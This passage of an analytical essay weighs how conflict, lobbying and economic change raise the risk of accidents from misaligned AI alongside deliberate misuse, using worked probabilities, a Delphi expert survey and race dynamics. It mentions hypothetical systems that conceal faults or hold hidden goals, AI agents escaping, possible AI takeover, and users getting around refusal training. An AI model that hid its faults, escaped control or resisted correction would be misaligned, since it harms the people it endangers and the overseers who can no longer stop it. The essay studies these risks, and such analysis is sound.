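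*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI companies have this kind of incentive to resist regulation, and compares it to the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and advertising. A possible example is California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky. He might have vetoed it even without any lobbying, so the case does not show how much the companies' opposition mattered.

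The AI industry has since put money into elections. Leading the Future, a group of political funds launched in August 2025, announced commitments of more than $100 million to support candidates who prefer light national rules to a patchwork of state laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

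AI companies and investors are therefore funding both sides of the argument, though the first of these sums is at least five times the second. Developers' influence does not always work against oversight, but it means the public's protection may depend partly on which developer is richer. A developer that now pays for stronger rules could also stop if those rules began to hurt its business.

### Losing the leverage to demand a halt

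Workers can sometimes stop an AI project by refusing to take part. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Some employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Google could not easily have replaced those engineers, but a company whose AI systems could write its software might be willing to lose engineers who object.

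*Gradual Disempowerment* extends this idea to whole societies. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. People can therefore influence them by striking, refusing orders or shopping elsewhere, as well as by voting. Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to do what people want. Citizens could still demand that a dangerous system be switched off, but officials would lose little by ignoring them.

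In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument by comparing AI to oil. A government that relies on oil revenue does not need an educated, productive population to tax, and may neglect its people. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have the same incentive.

Neither argument requires any AI system to be misaligned in the sense used here. Every system could do what its owner asked while ordinary people gradually lost influence. That loss matters for accident risk because the people endangered by a misaligned system would have less power to get it stopped.

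One premise is that governments respond to people mainly because they need people's work. Pensioners are a difficulty for this view, since they do little paid work but vote in large numbers, and democracies spend heavily on them. Norway is also a difficulty, since it gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil but has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse but doubt that many countries could build them in time.

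Autocracies with similar resource income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine by 2010, when Equatorial Guinea still had an infant death rate of 109 per thousand. The Intelligence Curse cites research suggesting that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they feared revolt. It argues that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear. This is plausible, but it also makes oil states an imperfect test, because their rulers still need human soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order.

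People with leverage may also use it to prevent a halt. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The dispute was not about a misaligned system, but many of the employees owned stakes in the company and might have resisted just as strongly if the board had ordered a long and expensive shutdown.

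The argument also depends on timing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, companies will still need workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies. In 2022, taxes on all companies supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average developed country. If a misaligned system has to be stopped in the next few years, most people will probably still have jobs they can strike from.

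Sharing AI profits with everyone would reduce inequality but could make a shutdown less popular. If a tax on AI companies paid every adult $1,000 a month, a six-month shutdown could cost each of them $6,000. Kulveit and colleagues add that the state gains leverage over people who live on such payments.

### Countries that cannot examine the systems they use

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed all 157 people on board, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. Ethiopia did not have the equipment to read the flight recorders and sent them to France. Without waiting for the results, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and dozens of other countries followed. The United States, where Boeing had designed the aircraft and regulators knew it best, did not ground it until 13 March.

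A country can therefore decide to stop using a foreign technology without being able to examine it, and may do so sooner than the country that makes it. But the governments that grounded the 737 MAX had two similar crashes as evidence. A misaligned AI system that conceals its faults might produce no such obvious evidence, and only someone with access to its records could find the faults. A foreign government also cannot switch off a model in an American data centre the way it can close its own airspace. It could order its hospitals to stop using the model, but agents running abroad might still break into the hospitals' computers.

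### Whether the rich can pay for everyone

Some public goods need only one generous contributor. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid to test whether people could deflect a dangerous one. The mission cost about $325 million, and the knowledge could protect every country, including those that paid nothing. Very rich donors can fund AI oversight in a similar way, as they have with METR's evaluations. Collecting the same money from millions of households would be much harder.

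In theory, someone will pay alone if they receive enough of the benefit. If contributions are multiplied by 1.6, a player who receives more than 62.5% of the pot profits from every dollar they contribute, whatever anyone else does. The shared-loss experiments do not test this, because no player could afford to reach the target alone. In Tavoni and colleagues' experiment, each rich player could pay at most €28 in the rounds they controlled, and their group still needed €84.

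Having more money did not make players more generous either. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports a Spanish experiment on a similar problem. ENN's *Wealthier people do less in the struggle against climate change* describes 54 groups of six people. In half the groups, everyone started with the same sum, and in the other half, players started with between €20 and €60 each. According to European Scientist's *Do wealthy people contribute less to the fight against climate change*, players with less money sometimes contributed up to twice as much as richer players, and about 80% of the richest behaved selfishly.

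Money also cannot buy everything needed to stop an AI system. A billionaire can pay evaluators but cannot make a developer admit them or shut down a model. Rich people and companies may prefer to protect only themselves. In April 2014, the city of Flint, Michigan, where about two in five people lived in poverty, began taking its water from a polluted local river. Residents complained, but officials told them the water was safe. In October, General Motors found that the water was corroding engine parts and arranged a different supply for its factory, but residents had to wait another year for one. Similarly, a bank that could afford its own defensive AI might protect its accounts from a misaligned system and then have little reason to campaign for a shutdown.

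Anger at the rich can sometimes improve oversight. In 1933, Senate investigators led by Ferdinand Pecora revealed that the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. had paid no income tax for two years. The hearings caused public outrage and helped Congress pass new financial laws. In 1934, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission to police the markets. Anger at AI billionaires could likewise help pass a law that gives inspectors access to their companies. But Rau and Stokes find that resentment of inequality also helps leaders who weaken democracy gain power. If such a leader stops the legislature from investigating and frightens the press, AI companies may face less effective inspection despite more public hostility.

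## How accident risk adds to the direct harms of misuse

Conflict encourages people to do harm with AI on purpose, and it also makes accidents more likely. An estimate that counts only the deliberate harm will therefore be too low.

### Combining the two risks

Imagine that in peacetime AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse and a 1% chance of causing one by accident. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

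1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 3.0%

In a conflict, misuse rises to 5% because governments have more reason to attack each other. Accident risk rises to 4% because people are worse at noticing and stopping misaligned systems. The chance of at least one catastrophe becomes

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.04) = 8.8%

If accident risk had stayed at 1%, the total would have been only 5.95%. In this invented example, an analyst who looked only at misuse would conclude that conflict adds three percentage points of risk, when it adds 5.8. Even if both sides kept a treaty that prevented all misuse, the remaining 4% accident risk would exceed the total peacetime risk.

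Conflict raises the risk of both misuse and accidents, so preventing it reduces both. If diplomats cut the chance of conflict from 50% to 25%, the risk of misuse would fall by 0.75 percentage points, but the total risk, including accidents, would fall by about 1.5 points. A government that ignored accidents would therefore underestimate the benefit of diplomacy by about half.

Conflict also makes the two kinds of catastrophe more likely to happen together. In the example, the chance of both rises from 0.02% in peacetime to 0.2% in a conflict. The second figure may be too low, because engineers repairing hospitals after a deliberate attack have less time to shut down a misaligned system. More overlap would reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe, which could be as low as 5%, if accidents happened only in conflicts that also brought a misuse catastrophe, or as high as 9%, if the two never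 coincided.

### Counting one disaster twice

Combining the risks of misuse and accidents can count one catastrophe twice, which is different from a war causing two catastrophes. If an army's hacking agents spread from enemy railways to hospitals in a neutral country, a military analyst may list this as an attack and a safety researcher may list it as an accident. If such events account for one percentage point of both the 5% risk from misuse and the 4% risk from accidents, removing the duplicate leaves 3% for accidents and a total of 7.85%.

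Listing conflict as a third risk can also lead to double counting, because the 5.8 points that conflict adds in the example consist entirely of misuse and accidents. A separate entry for an "AI arms race" should include only harm the race causes in other ways, such as by starting a war fought with ordinary weapons.

### Cases near the line

Misuse and accidents differ in whose aim the harm serves, so one event can involve both. A general might order AI agents to disable the cargo system at an enemy port. If training had rewarded the agents for every computer they disabled, they might go on to disable computers at a nearby hospital. The damage to the port would be misuse and the damage to the hospital an accident, unless the general expected and wanted the agents to spread, which would make both misuse. Someone counting catastrophes can classify the event by whichever part did the most damage,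 as long as they count it only once.

Other writers would classify the hospital case differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an action misaligned if the system knows that its developer did not intend it, and a mistake if the system does not realise that it is causing harm. Grey and Segerie reserve the word "accident" for harm that people or AI systems cause without realising it. On these definitions, the classification depends on whether the agents knew the hospital was not part of the port, which may be hard to establish. The 2025 paper also counts harm as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, so an attack by an army that built its own agents would not qualify. This suits the paper's purpose of grouping risks by what can be done about them, but a count of the harm war does has to include such attacks.

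Releasing a system with a known fault is a harder case. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights. Managers approved the launch anyway, and all seven people on board died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the gradual acceptance of such warning signs the normalisation of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI developers may drift towards failure in a similar way, without negligence or malice, even if they complete every safety process.

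A company might know that its model hides an error in one task out of 10,000, but release it anyway because a rival is about to release a better one. If customers give the model 10 million tasks, the company can expect about 1,000 hidden errors. These errors are accidents because nobody wants them, but the company could predict them almost with certainty.

Distinguishing accidents from misuse helps to show which remedies would work. Screening customers for criminals would not have prevented the hidden errors, but delaying the release might have. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* objects to dividing existential risks into these two categories. It predicts reckless and negligent deployment, and argues that most of the risk is structural, like climate change. The objection is a fair warning against treating accidents as nobody's fault, since a court could still punish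 the company.

AI can also cause harm without misuse or an accident in this sense. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI* gives the example of AI destabilising nuclear deterrence. Two countries might install warning systems that work as intended but leave leaders so little time to decide that one launches missiles in a panic. This risk would add to the 8.8%.

Finally, an attacker may disguise misuse as an accident by claiming that its system malfunctioned. Suppose a conflict involves 30 deliberate attacks and 20 accidents, and attackers blame ten of the attacks on malfunctions. The public will hear of 20 attacks and 30 accidents, and one in three claims of malfunction will be false. If there had been only two real accidents, five in six claims would be false, and few people would believe them. Frequent accidents can therefore encourage misuse by making the excuse more believable, which helps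 attackers avoid retaliation.

### Measures that lower one risk and raise the other

A developer that keeps its model secret and gives few people access makes the model harder to steal, but may also keep out evaluators who could find a hidden goal. If secrecy cut the peacetime risk of misuse from 2% to 1% but raised accident risk from 1% to 3%, the total would rise from 3.0% to 4.0%. Giving a few vetted evaluators close access could avoid much of the increase in accident risk and would add little to the risk of theft.

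Publishing a model's weights has roughly the opposite effect. Independent researchers with little money can look for faults, but criminals can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publication also makes some accidents harder to prevent, because the developer can no longer control how people run the model or recall a copy that turns out to be misaligned. However, it reduces one misuse risk by making it harder for a small group to keep powerful AI for itself.

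Even giving AI the right goals could increase misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that a would-be dictator cannot carry out a long plan with a system that ignores orders. Methods that make AI more obedient therefore make it more useful to people with bad aims. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this training.

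Features that let operators shut down or correct an AI system can also make it easier to misuse. Operators who can change a system's goals can repair it when something goes wrong, but a thief who takes control of it can also give it new goals. A system that resists every change would be harder to misuse and much harder to stop. Partial success at making AI controllable could be the worst outcome, if it produces a system obedient enough to help in an attack but not reliable enough to stay under control afterwards.

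Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some safety measures avoid this trade-off. Less racing, outside risk assessments before deployment and clearer legal liability could reduce both risks. So could research on keeping a model's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile instructions, although this stability would also preserve any bad goal the model already had. They therefore favour putting more weight on social measures than on narrow technical ones.

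They also argue that social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. They reason that society, whether at war or at peace, could do little to stop a sufficiently powerful system once it set out to disempower humanity. If they are right, conflict raises the risk of such a takeover mainly by making developers less careful beforehand and people less likely to notice the danger while they can still act. If people lose control gradually, conflict has more time to affect the outcome.

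### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause, within five years, a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They first assumed no new precautions, then assumed practical, cost-effective ones.

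| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

All of these except misaligned AI were among the five most severe risks in the study. Saeri and colleagues ranked severity by the average harm experts expected, including smaller harms, so false information could rank above misaligned AI despite a lower chance of catastrophe. The order near the top is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap.

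These percentages can't be added up because the categories overlap. Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or deception, can do harm through misuse, misalignment or simple failure, so this category overlaps with two others. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is closer to a risk factor, and a misaligned model that a company released too early could count under both that category and misalignment.

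Weapons and misaligned AI overlap less, but their combined risk is still unclear. The experts did not estimate the chance of more than one catastrophe happening, and Saeri and colleagues think the outcomes are probably correlated. The chance of at least one of the two could be anywhere from 21% to 38%, depending on how likely both are to happen.

The estimates may also be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk with no record as forecasters, and worried experts may have been more willing to take part. Participants in forecasting tournaments have given estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for much larger catastrophes, defined in one case as at least 800 million deaths. Each expert on the panel rated only the risks they knew about, so the groups that rated weapons and misalignment only partly overlapped.

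The study did not examine how war would change the estimates. The fall in competitive dynamics from 16.6% to 7% suggests that experts think precautions can greatly reduce the risk from racing, but risks that start higher can also fall further.

### Three dangers in one race

The risks in a race between countries can also increase one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers for a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. If a rival won and used its AI to dominate others, that would be misuse, whereas loss of control would be an accident.

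A government that fears its rival will gain a decisive advantage in AI may consider attacking first, or may automate military decisions so that it can react faster. It may also misjudge its chances in a war, because AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles. The same fear may lead it to spend less time on safety and keep its work secret, which makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on research into controlling AI. Racing harder to avoid being overtaken therefore increases the risks of war and of losing control of AI.

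Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and worry that American talk of a race could provoke one. They do not estimate how large any of the three dangers is.

They suggest that countries share solutions to misalignment, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These locks make a bomb safer without making it more powerful. Some AI safety methods may be less suitable for sharing. Two of the three writers argued in their earlier paper that a method that makes a rival's AI follow orders more reliably also makes it a better weapon. Tools that detect hidden goals or stop an escaped system may be safer to share.

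### Whether accidents deserve much weight

A sceptic could accept all this and still think accidents hardly matter, because deliberate harm is much more likely. Criminals and armies already use AI to do harm, while no misaligned system has yet caused a catastrophe. If the risk in a conflict were 5% from misuse and 0.05% from accidents, eliminating accidents would only reduce the total from 5.05% to 5%.

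However, that calculation treats all catastrophes as equally bad. People who misuse AI usually want to survive and enjoy what they gain, which limits how much destruction they want, while a misaligned system may have no such limit. If a misuse catastrophe would kill a million people and an accident would kill 500 million, a 5% risk of misuse means 50,000 expected deaths and a 0.05% risk of an accident means 250,000. But misuse could also kill hundreds of millions, for example through an engineered pandemic. Multiplying a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous death toll can also make almost any danger seem urgent, so this argument requires some evidence that the probability of an accident is not negligible.

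Rendall and colleagues point out that a threat that is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, is not necessarily improbable. This answers people who dismiss the danger as science fiction, but it does not show that the danger is likely. The repeated escapes of AI agents in 2026 are better evidence of that, although they did little damage. The experts in the Delphi study put the risk from misaligned AI at about four-fifths of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. Even if they overestimated the first risk tenfold and estimated the second correctly, accidents would be about 8% as likely as deliberate attacks, rather than the sceptic's 1%.

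We often don't need to know the exact ratio of the two risks, because measures such as slowing a race reduce both. The ratio matters more when a measure lowers one risk but raises the other. In the earlier example, secrecy that halved misuse and tripled accidents raised the total risk from 3.0% to 4.0%. If accident risk had started at 0.05% instead of 1%, the same secrecy would have lowered the total from about 2.0% to 1.1%.
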